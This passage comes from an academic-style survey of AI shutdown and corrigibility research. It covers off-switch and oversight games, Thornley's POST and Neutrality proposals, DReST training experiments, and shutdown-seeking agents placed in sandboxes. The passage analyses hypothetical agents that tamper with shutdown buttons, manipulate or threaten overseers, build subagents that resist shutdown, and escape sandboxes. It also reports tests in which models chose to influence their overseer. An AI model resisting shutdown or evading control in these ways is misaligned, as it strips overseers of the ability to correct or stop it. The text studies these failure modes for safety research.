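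The agent therefore bypasses a rational human whose goals it shares. Carey and Everitt would call its policy beneficial but not obedient, because a user who wanted to stop the legacy code could not. In this example, always waiting lowers the user's average payoff by 3/4.

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the agent knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. Never waiting is optimal if the human knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. However, the agent can wait less when the human knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always waits if the user knows only the first digit. If the user knows the full version number, the agent runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Because the agent waits only for the other type, the user can tell which code it has, and knowing the full version number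 lets the user act on this.

Explicit communication can solve the problem. If the agent could tell the user which type of code it has, the agent could always wait and the user could approve only the two compatible combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But if the user told the agent the version number instead, the agent could get the same average without ever waiting. When communication is limited, allowing the agent one more possible message can turn an agent that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

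These results assume a single round and no penalty for asking. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original game's main results also require feedback to carry no penalty. For the agent that is 95% sure of its plan, even an infallible human adds only 3.8 − 3.55 = 0.25, so it won't ask if the penalty for asking is larger than that. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of the partially observable game but rewards waiting directly, so that deference no longer depends on what the human and the agent each know.

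### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds and includes the cost of asking. It leaves a trained system unmodified and adds a layer that decides when to consult a human. At each step, the layer chooses to "play" or "ask", while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can shut the system down or change its action only if the layer asks and the human oversees at the same step.

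Their first theorem shows that if a layer switches from asking to playing at one step and the switch benefits the agent, it doesn't harm the human. The theorem requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*, in which a single shared function tracks how much either player gains or loses by changing their own policy. It also requires that the human get no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but the theorem is then trivial, since whatever benefits one benefits the other.

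The conclusion weakens if the human's and agent's rewards differ. If each player's reward can depart from a common reward by up to κ per step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1−γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, whereas reaching the goal in Overman and Bayati's grid experiment earns a reward of 10.

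Their second theorem uses a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, then one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can lower the total penalty through a safe change to their own policy alone. Designers have to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, and the layer learns to ask because of that specification, whereas in the off-switch game the agent asks because the human has information the agent lacks.

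In the grid experiment, Overman and Bayati trained a system to reach a goal and then placed lava across its usual route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so its corrections were random safe moves. During training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and both players' intervention rates fell from about 50% to 28.2%. Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations in 144 scenarios where AI assistants operate tools such as email and payment services, but a language model played the human in that experiment.

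Even a well-trained layer of this kind may not be obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense, because when it chooses to play, the human can't stop the action. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impossible or impractical.

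## Agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs

An agent that defers because the human knows better stops deferring once it has nothing more to learn from the human. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents to allow shutdown even then, so he proposes training them to have no preference about how long they run. They would then gain nothing by influencing when people shut them down. The proposal responds to a theorem he published in 2024 about the preferences that lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button.

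### Thornley's theorem

Suppose the chance that someone presses the button is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. As Thorstad restates the theorem, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed to what it expects to get with the button pressed. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause the press. The proof makes six assumptions:

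- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It likes a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards.
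- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Suppose the agent prefers the outcome in which the button is not pressed. It gets that outcome with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 if it tampers to prevent a press. It tampers because it prefers the higher probability and has no objection to tampering.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between the two outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a companion result of Thornley's, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of the two. But theorems of this sort assume that the agent's preferences are complete, as *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) points out, and Thornley proposes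 dropping that assumption.

### Incomplete preferences and POST

Many people who can't choose between a career in law and one in music would still have no preference if the legal job paid an extra £100 a year, even though they would prefer that job to the same job without the £100. They aren't indifferent between the two careers, because if they were, the extra £100 would make them prefer law.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between X and Y. The agent is indifferent if any improvement to either one would create a preference. It has a preferential gap if some improvement or worsening would leave it without a preference. An agent's preferences are incomplete if they contain at least one gap. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference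 if it would choose between them at random.

His main condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a complete run of the agent, and its length is the time before shutdown. POST requires that

1. the agent has a preference between many pairs of runs of the same length, and
2. it lacks a preference between every pair of runs of different lengths.

Suppose an agent collects coins and satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). It prefers a long run with 10 coins to a long run with 9, and a short run with 2 coins to a short run with 1. But it has no preference between a short run with 2 coins and a long run with 10, or 11, or a million. If it were indifferent between the short run with 2 coins and the long run with 10, it would prefer the long run with 11 to that short run. It lacks that preference, so its preferences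 must be incomplete.

### From POST to neutrality

POST alone might seem to make matters worse. If the agent saw resisting shutdown as choosing a longer run and allowing it as choosing a shorter one, it would choose between them at random and sometimes resist.

Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces such a choice. Resisting makes a long run more likely but not certain, so both options are lotteries in which either length is possible. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never raise it by updating on evidence, and might accept ruinous bets against that length. Thornley therefore expects capable agents to give every length some positive probability, whichever option they choose.

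He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. The next step is to show that the agent has preferences *only* between same-length lotteries. This follows from POST and three other conditions:

- *Negative Dominance*: an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y must prefer some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y.
- *Acyclicity*: the agent's preferences never go round in a circle.
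- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if the agent has any preference between lotteries whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it must also prefer one prospect to another whenever that prospect turns out better in nearly every circumstance and worse in none.

If two lotteries have no lengths in common, the agent has no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other, so Negative Dominance rules out a preference between the lotteries. The proof is harder when the lotteries share some lengths but not all. For this case, Thornley uses six prospects and three equally likely circumstances. Each prospect specifies the money earned and the length of the run in each circumstance.

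| Prospect | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A is better than B in circumstances 1 and 2. In circumstance 3 the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference. If two circumstances out of three count as "nearly every", Non-Arbitrariness makes the agent prefer A to B. The same reasoning makes it prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. Acyclicity rules out this cycle, so the agent can't have any preference between partly overlapping lotteries. A stricter reading of "nearly every" needs a longer table but gives the same result.

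The last condition is *Neutrality*. Thornley expects that competent agents won't give anything up to shift probability among prospects they have no preference between. For example, someone with no favourite ice cream flavour won't bribe the shop assistant to bias the wheel that decides which flavour they get. Neutrality applies this to runs of different lengths. If X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y given each possible length and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

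Suppose a short run yields 2 coins and a long run yields 10, and the agent can spend one coin to raise the chance of a long run from 0.5 to 0.99.

| Choice | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected coins | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the coin | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Pay | 1 | 9 | 0.99 | 8.92 | 5 |

An agent that maximises expected coins pays the coin, but a neutral agent doesn't, because paying would leave it with one coin fewer whether the run is short or long. The result is the same for any fixed weights on the two run lengths, not only equal ones.

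To conclude that the agent won't resist shutdown, Thornley adds two more conditions. The first, Maximality, is that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the options that remain. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for each run length and better for some run length. When both conditions hold, a neutral agent never resists. Thornley thinks the second condition holds in almost every situation, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

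### Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't determine how an agent should weigh its results in short runs against its results in long ones. In Thornley's example, a money-making agent can take $1 now and earn nothing later, or invest and earn nothing now but $3 later if it is still running. Taking the money is better in a short run ($1 against $0), and investing is better in a long one ($3 against $1). An agent that couldn't choose sensibly in such cases would be of little use.

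*Neutrality+* fills the gap. For same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l).

X_l is what option X gives the agent if the run has length l, and u_l is the agent's expected utility for runs of that length. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given X. Leaving those probabilities out makes the agent act as if it couldn't affect how long it runs. Investing now scores 3, and the alternative scores 2.

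The derivation requires Neutrality, transitivity and the usual axioms of expected utility for runs of the same length. It also requires a weak independence condition. If an agent is indifferent between two lotteries with the same probability distribution over lengths, it must remain indifferent when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Utilities at different lengths also need a common scale. Thornley sets this scale by counting two improvements as equal when the agent is indifferent between two even gambles, one offering an improvement in the shorter run and the other an improvement in the longer run.

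We can follow the proof using the investment example. If we write each option as a pair of short-run and long-run earnings, investing is ($0, $3) and taking the money now is ($1, $1).

1. Construct a slightly worse version of investing, ($0, $2.60), with each length equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to this lottery, whatever the real chance of each length.
2. Move $1.20 from the long run to the short run, which gives ($1.20, $1.40). The common scale and the independence condition make the agent indifferent to this change.
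3. The new lottery is better than ($1, $1) at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to taking the money now.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the money now.

The same construction works whenever one option has the higher total, because there is always enough to redistribute.

Thornley notes that designers can choose how much a dollar at each length counts in the sum, so the agent need not act as though all lengths were equally likely. If they train the agent so that a dollar at one length counts for half as much as a dollar at another, it acts as though the first length were half as likely as the second. In the investment example, the agent would take the money now if short-run dollars counted for more than twice as much as long-run dollars. The weights therefore determine how patient the agent is, which Thornley sees as an advantage over utility indifference,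 under which an agent invests for the long term even when it is about to be switched off.

### Resistance that costs nothing

If the agent could raise the chance of a long run from 0.5 to 0.99 without giving anything up, it would get 2 or 10 coins either way. It would therefore have no preference, and by Maximality it would sometimes resist. Thornley answers that resisting almost always requires giving something up, and that people can give the agent more reasons not to do it, for example by training it to dislike resisting or by pledging to stop trading with agents caught resisting. Even a weak, inconsistent aversion would be enough to make the agent prefer not to resist.

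The harder cases are those where the agent resists shutdown as a by-product of its ordinary work. In Thornley's example, a neutral agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because any other site would mean fewer paperclips. He calls this resistance accidental, since the agent would have left the button alone had it been elsewhere, and he suggests installing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

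Extra switches work for factories but less well for people. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample to the indifference methods, manipulating the human earns a small reward whether or not it changes the human's request. A neutral agent earns that reward in runs of every length, so Neutrality requires the manipulation. The switches don't help if the manipulated person is the one who would use them.

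Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to maintain its off switch. A neutral agent won't use resources to repair a broken switch if the repair only makes short runs more likely. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair such a fault or at least report it. Designers would have to make repairs valuable to the agent in runs of every length.

### Subagents

A neutral agent might build other agents because they are useful, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an AI to make new agents is to copy itself, and its copies would be neutral too. To make capable agents that weren't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process and solve an alignment problem of its own. He also thinks people could more easily watch for this one activity than for every possible form of resistance.

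The reply is weaker if the agent can hand its work to a system that somebody else built. It also leaves open how the agent values what happens after its own shutdown. Thornley's examples count only the paperclips made before shutdown. Suppose instead that the agent cares about the total number ever made, and that a subagent that ignores shutdown requests would keep making them. Such a subagent could improve the outcomes of both short and long runs, in which case a neutral agent would build it. Under Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience, shutdown hasn't happened until the subagents have stopped. POST would need an equally broad definition of shutdown, or a restriction on how the agent values what happens afterwards, to exclude this case.

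### Choosing which runs are long

Neutrality+ evaluates an option by what it yields *given* each run length. An agent can raise this conditional yield without increasing its overall yield by arranging for good runs to be long and bad runs to be short. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news".

In a case that Thornley adapts from them, an agent earns $2 for certain and then learns the result of a coin toss. If the toss is unlucky, the agent continues running but earns nothing more. If it is lucky, the agent could earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down first. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss is lucky.

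| Choice | Unlucky, long run ($2) | Lucky, short run ($2) | Lucky, long run ($5) | Average given a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

The other cells give probabilities. Building the robot leaves the agent's earnings in a short run at $2 but raises its average in a long run from $2.50 to $3.33, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The compensating term in utility indifference has the same weakness.

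Thornley's main reply is that the agent has to commit itself before it hears the news. Once it has, each remaining way of resisting still uses resources and brings no compensating gain. Making the commitment also takes resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent's earnings fall to $1 in a short run and $2.33 in a long one, and under Neutrality+ it should not build the robot. With equal weights, though, the robot is still worth building if it costs less than about 42 cents.

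He argues that commitments requiring few resources would at least be easy to detect. Hiding the robot would take extra resources and serve only to prevent an early shutdown, so a neutral agent wouldn't hide it, even if building it openly made immediate shutdown 99% likely. If a hidden commitment requiring few resources were available, the agent would probably do best by committing to shut itself down after all but the very best news, which would be fairly harmless. These predictions are reasonable for typical cases, but they depend on how many resources commitments take and how easily people can spot them, which the theorem doesn't establish.

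Selection can also work through what the agent learns about itself. Suppose that allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting yields none in a short run and 10 in a long one, because an agent that has resisted successfully must be powerful. Neutrality does not settle the choice, but Neutrality+ with equal weights favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley points out that surviving after barely resisting would be even stronger evidence of power. With his numbers, the agent therefore makes only a token effort, which raises its chance of a long run from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects this effect to fade as the agent becomes surer of its own abilities, while the disadvantages of resisting remain.

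### Harm before shutdown

An agent that ignores its effect on the length of the run can be reckless. Thornley's money-making agent can work for $1, which makes early shutdown very unlikely, or steal $2, which makes early shutdown 99% likely. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 either way. Stealing earns a dollar more than working whether the run is short or long, so the agent steals, even though its expected earnings are then about $3, compared with about $100 for working.

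Thornley offers three replies. First, any design short of full alignment will sometimes produce choices that people dislike. Second, the agent that steals still lets people shut it down. Third, after shutting it down, they can retrain it to care about not stealing, and Neutrality then requires it to work. On this view, POST is the only thing designers have to get right the first time, because a neutral agent will let them correct everything else.

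The third reply is persuasive for thefts of $2, but it depends on the damage before shutdown being small enough to recover from. In Carey and Everitt's terms, POST is relevant to obedience but ensures neither caution nor vigilance, so someone still has to notice the theft and ask for shutdown.

If being run over counted as shutdown, a neutral robot might also walk into traffic, since that would only end its work early. Thornley suggests that "shutdown" could instead mean receiving a particular signal. A robot destroyed by a car before it receives the signal is then still in the same run, but a worse one. Suppose crossing at once gives the robot an even chance of scoring 4 points or none, for an average of 2, while waiting gives it 3 for certain. The robot then waits. With this definition, however, Neutrality covers only whether the signal arrives. An agent that received the signal and carried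 on working might do better in a run of the same length, so designers would have to make sure by other means that the agent stops.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and several colleagues designed a reward for training agents to satisfy POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of rounds in the same small environment without being able to observe or remember how long its earlier runs were. In round i, a coin of value c earns it

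λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here k is the number of lengths available, a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length in this series, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. m is the most coins the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m gives a perfect short run and a perfect long run the same starting reward of 1, so a long run earns no extra reward for having more coins available. The factor in front penalises repetition. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, choosing the same length in the second run as in the first multiplies the reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. An agent that can't remember its last choice can't alternate between lengths, so it does best by choosing at random.

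The original tests used a simple learning method on a single gridworld, a grid of squares in which the agent moves around collecting coins. Cullen and colleagues extended them to neural networks and to environments the agents hadn't seen in training. Each of their gridworlds has a button that delays shutdown. They used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents on 976 gridworlds for 100 million steps, then tested them on 200 others.

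They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a coin the model can reach without pressing the button and a more valuable one it can reach only by pressing it. The test set had 1,000 questions with larger coin values.

The *neutrality* score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l). With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. The default agents in the table received an ordinary reward for coins.

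| Agent | Reward | Usefulness in tests | Neutrality in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model | Default | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

For a single choice between two lengths, a neutrality of 0.747 corresponds to a split of roughly 79 to 21. Cullen and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because the theory requires only that the agent choose between lengths substantially at random. On the 1,000 test questions, the default language model always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST model pressed it 436 times and took the best available coin in every case.

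The DReST agents were more useful than the default ones in new gridworlds, which Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected. In training, the default PPO agent had scored higher for usefulness (0.947 against 0.886). They suggest that choosing randomly keeps agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely. Training on more varied gridworlds also improved test scores. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on only the 34 basic designs scored 0.510 for usefulness and 0.524 for neutrality in tests, while those trained on the full set, which adds rotated, reflected and shifted versions, scored 0.739 and 0.805.

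These scores measure POST, but the argument about shutdown concerns lotteries. In a further experiment closer to that argument, Cullen and colleagues gave the language models 100 questions about whether to influence a human overseer who would decide when to shut them down. Their sample question offers this choice:

| Choice | Chance of late shutdown | Coins if early | Coins if late | Expected coins |
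|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't influence | 0.1 | 21 | 46 | 23.5 |
| Influence | 0.75 | 8 | 30 | 24.5 |

Influencing the overseer gives more coins on average but fewer at either run length, so a neutral agent would never do it. The default models did it 91% of the time and the DReST models 47% of the time.

This is a large improvement, but it isn't neutrality, because 47% is about what tossing a coin between the two answers would give. The training may have taught the models to randomise whenever a question mentions early and late shutdown. This is close to the worry that Thornley set aside when he argued that competent agents would choose between lotteries and allow shutdown every time. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to future work. For now, the experiments support the claim that DReST can instil POST in simple settings, but they give some reason to doubt that agents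 that satisfy POST will automatically allow shutdown.

### What a request tells the agent

Thorstad questions whether the theorem describes the situation people worry about. In the theorem, the agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to stop. He adds an earlier step in which a human may request shutdown, and argues that the request changes two things.

A shutdown request changes the agent's beliefs, as in the off-switch game, so an agent that preferred to keep running may prefer to stop once someone warns it that continuing could be disastrous. The request also makes tampering with the button an act against someone's wishes. An agent that respects human wishes may be willing to disable a button that nobody wants to press, but object to disabling it after someone has asked it to shut down. Such an agent violates the theorem's last assumption. Thorstad compares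 it to his dog, which would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the theorem alone to show that advanced agents will resist shutdown, because that conclusion also requires an assumption about what the agents care about. But an emphatic warning from a human gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent's goal includes the human's interests. To an agent that cares only about coins, a request to stop is mainly evidence that someone is about to press the button, which makes preventing the press more urgent. Thornley designed POST for agents like this, and Cullen and colleagues describe it as a backstop in case of misalignment. Thorstad replies that being less than fully aligned is a long way from being so indifferent to people as to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that those who fear such agents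 should defend the assumption that agents will be that indifferent.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad also objects that longer runs are often worth having. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they end up in jail for it. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses the delay button, which extends the run to five steps and lets the agent collect more coins. A standard agent presses the button, while a DReST agent presses it only some of the time. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

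If a short run has 2 coins and a long run has 10, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 6 on average, 4 fewer than one that always extends the run. If the long run has 1,000 coins, the loss is 499. Thorstad is right that the loss has no upper limit in coins, although with two equally likely lengths it never exceeds half the coins in the long run.

Thornley had already answered a similar charge of irrationality. In the example he discusses, a shady character demands $10 to protect your car, and you reason that you would be better off not paying whether or not your windscreen gets smashed. This reasoning is a mistake because you would rather pay $10 and keep the windscreen than save the money and lose it. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for the longer run, so the same reasoning isn't a mistake by its own standards.

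This defends the agent's consistency but does little for its user, who may well prefer the longer run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They rely on Thornley's argument that an agent satisfying Neutrality+ would stop choosing lengths at random in the real world and would pursue its goals competently, including by making long-term investments. Even so, it wouldn't spend one coin to raise the chance of a long run from 0.5 to 0.99, so the user loses 2.92 coins on average. The loss is unavoidable because the same refusal keeps the agent from resisting shutdown. The loss matters less where people decide how long the agent runs and can extend a useful run themselves. Thorstad thinks that whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and he considers it unproven that they are likely to.

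### When the human's preferences are incomplete

Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, but in the human rather than the agent. They study assistance games such as the off-switch game, where the agent learns from a person's choices. Developers often train language models on similar data, which they collect by asking people which of two answers they prefer. People usually have to pick one even if they find the answers incomparable.

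Someone who must choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes complete preferences will treat these reversals as errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person appears only boundedly rational, and in the off-switch game an agent has less reason to defer to someone who seems to make mistakes. Forcing people to choose can therefore weaken the agent's reason to accept supervision, even when the people are perfectly rational. The remedy is to let them answer that they can't compare the options, and to give the agent a preference model that can represent this answer.

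This proposal does not change the agent's attitude to the length of its runs, so it neither supports POST nor competes with it. Benavoli and colleagues handle the shutdown instruction differently, by ranking obedience to it above any amount of success at the task.

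## Ranking shutdown or deference above the task

Benavoli and colleagues use *lexicographic priority* to rank obedience to the shutdown instruction above the task. The agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. The ranking can have more than two levels. In a language model, for example, shutdown could rank first, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's.

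Other designs rank shutdown or deference above the task. A shutdown-seeking agent's main goal is to be switched off, and it does the task because that is its best way to reach this goal. Nayebi's agent puts waiting for human approval first and treats switching itself off as a violation.

### Rewards that make an agent seek shutdown

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies idealised agents that maximise their total future reward. It defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. Death adds nothing to the total, so these agents treat it as a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if all its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative. For example, an agent that receives 0.6 per step prefers to continue, but if its designers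 subtract 1 from every reward, it receives −0.4 per step and prefers to die.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. The agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent is itself a safety risk.

An agent that has to learn about its environment can also draw the wrong conclusion from surviving. Suppose a shutdown button works half the time, but the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the button works half the time or never works. After three failed presses, it puts the probability that the button ever works at 1/9 and gives the next press about a 6% chance of success, when the true chance is 50%. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that their learning agent's estimate of the risk of death on the course it is following tends to zero, however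 high the risk is, because the agent never observes its own death. A shutdown-seeking agent might therefore give up on an unreliable button and try something more drastic.

### Making the task the route to shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent the single final goal of being shut down. Such an agent would be useless if it could switch itself off immediately, so they propose placing it in an "unfriendly environment" where it can't do so alone unless it develops a dangerous capability. If the designers are worried about hacking, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer the agent access in exchange for completing tasks. The agent would then do the tasks unless it could hack the safe, in which case it would open it and switch itself off. If they are worried about internet access, they could put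 the shutdown procedure on a website.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) adds two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is weak enough that the agent can escape it with any capability that approaches a dangerous level, and a simple, fast and reliable off switch sits just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. To guard against manipulation, the inner sandbox could open when the agent solves puzzles about what other people believe, provided the puzzles are easier than manipulating real people.

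The invented numbers below are the chances that each method gets the agent shut down. They illustrate how this should work and where it can fail.

| Agent | Do the task | Open the safe | Frighten people into shutting it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at everything | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Skilled hacker | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Skilled manipulator | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The weak agent does the task and the hacker switches itself off, as intended. The manipulator's dangerous skill doesn't open the safe, so it frightens people instead. The design therefore requires every agent capable of serious harm to have a harmless way to shut down that works better than the harmful ones.

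Conitzer also considers making helpfulness a secondary goal, which the agent pursues if it fails to get itself shut down. If shutdown has strict priority, the agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to improve its chance of shutdown by one in a billion, so it might never start the task. Conitzer recognises that agents may waste effort on escape attempts, but expects designers to be able to make stopping these attempts the best choice after a short while. Stopping is the best choice only if further attempts have no chance of success, the task itself improves the agent's chance of shutdown, or the priority is less than strict.

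Goldstein and Robinson claim two further advantages for shutdown. It is easier to describe than human flourishing. For instance, it could mean that the agent's computing use falls below a threshold. Shutdown also prevents excessive checking afterwards. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips may keep using resources to confirm the count, but an agent that has shut down can't keep checking.

### Causing harm to get switched off

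Soares and colleagues worried that an agent without access to its shutdown button would do harm to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson regard this as a flaw in the environment that designers can find and fix, because the failure ends with the agent switched off. In their example, an agent that should produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones instead. The designers shut it down and build a new version that gains less from misbehaving than from doing its task. One way to do this is a "slow shutdown", which cuts a misbehaving agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but is not quite off. If this lowered the agent's chance of successful manipulation from 0.95 to 0.5, the agent would do the task instead.

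This reply works for disturbing pictures, but it assumes that people can recover from whatever the first version does. It also requires them to leave a misbehaving agent slightly on. Elsewhere, Goldstein and Robinson rely on the opposite response. If an agent tries to disempower humanity before shutting down, so that nobody can interfere, they point out that people could let it shut down at once. But if agents expect people to give in, threatening people becomes a good way to get switched off. Their stronger reply is that an attack on humanity might provoke people into blocking the shutdown, so an ordinary attempt to shut down is more reliable. This holds only if the agent can make an ordinary attempt.

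They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test a development process, and then deploying agents with other goals. The deployed agents would have no reason to provoke a shutdown, but they would also lack the tripwire.

### Making sure it stays off

An agent that wants to be off permanently has a reason to stop people from restarting it. It might leave successors to guard the switch. Goldstein and Robinson note that it might also try to destroy the world if it believes that every copy of itself must stop too. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown may instead set up defences to protect itself while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson expect agents that want permanent shutdown to have less reason for such precautions. They also argue that an agent that is thinking can be certain it hasn't been shut down, so it can't falsely believe that it has. This removes one reason for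 repeated checking, but it doesn't remove the agent's concern about being restarted later.

On subagents, they reply that an agent faces the same difficulty as human designers, since anything it builds might have the wrong goal. The agent would therefore prefer to build safe subagents, probably ones that also seek shutdown. This is reasonable for subagents that help with the task. It is less convincing for successors that start work after the original agent is off, because their misbehaviour matters to that agent only if it leads to a restart. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown would help here because it includes subagents. An agent whose goal was shutdown in this sense would fail to achieve it if it left guards behind.

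Conitzer would tell the agent to shut down "gracefully and quickly" and combine this with research on limiting an agent's effects on the world. He gives several examples of how an agent might still delay:

- Its training to complete every objective makes it finish the secondary task first, perhaps after major changes to the world.
- It expects similar AIs to choose as it does, so it stays on to help them shut down, taking this as evidence that they will help it.
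- It takes years to find a way out, by which time people depend on it.

For the last case, he recommends puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves.

### Staying on to collect the steps

Training can also produce an agent that values approaching shutdown more than reaching it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards learned from human choices. People often choose something because of what it leads to, but common learning methods then reward the thing itself. If people want an agent to shut down, the learned reward may also reward steps towards shutdown, and the agent can keep running to repeat those steps.

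Their main example has three states. In the ordinary state, the agent gets a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the ordinary state. The table uses ε = 0.01, M = 100 and a learned reward that wrongly gives the intermediate state +5.

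| Policy | True average reward | Learned average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but the agent can collect it at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind produces the worst possible policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. Shutdown is an extreme case because the agent can reach it only once. A real example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ended the game. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

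Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge a similar failure, in which the agent comes to value pressing the button and disables the shutdown mechanism so that it can press it again. One solution they mention, the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied, would also help with valuable steps. If each step toward the button earned −0.1 and every other step earned −1, being off would still be better, with a reward of 0. But designers would have to keep the learned reward below zero, because a single repeatable step with a positive reward would be enough to keep the agent running.

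### When the safety valve works

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the method can prevent dangerous systems from ever existing. He describes each AI by a list of capability scores and assumes that, for every dangerous list, some list with lower scores meets four conditions:

1. It is sufficient to escape the inner sandbox, as is any list above it.
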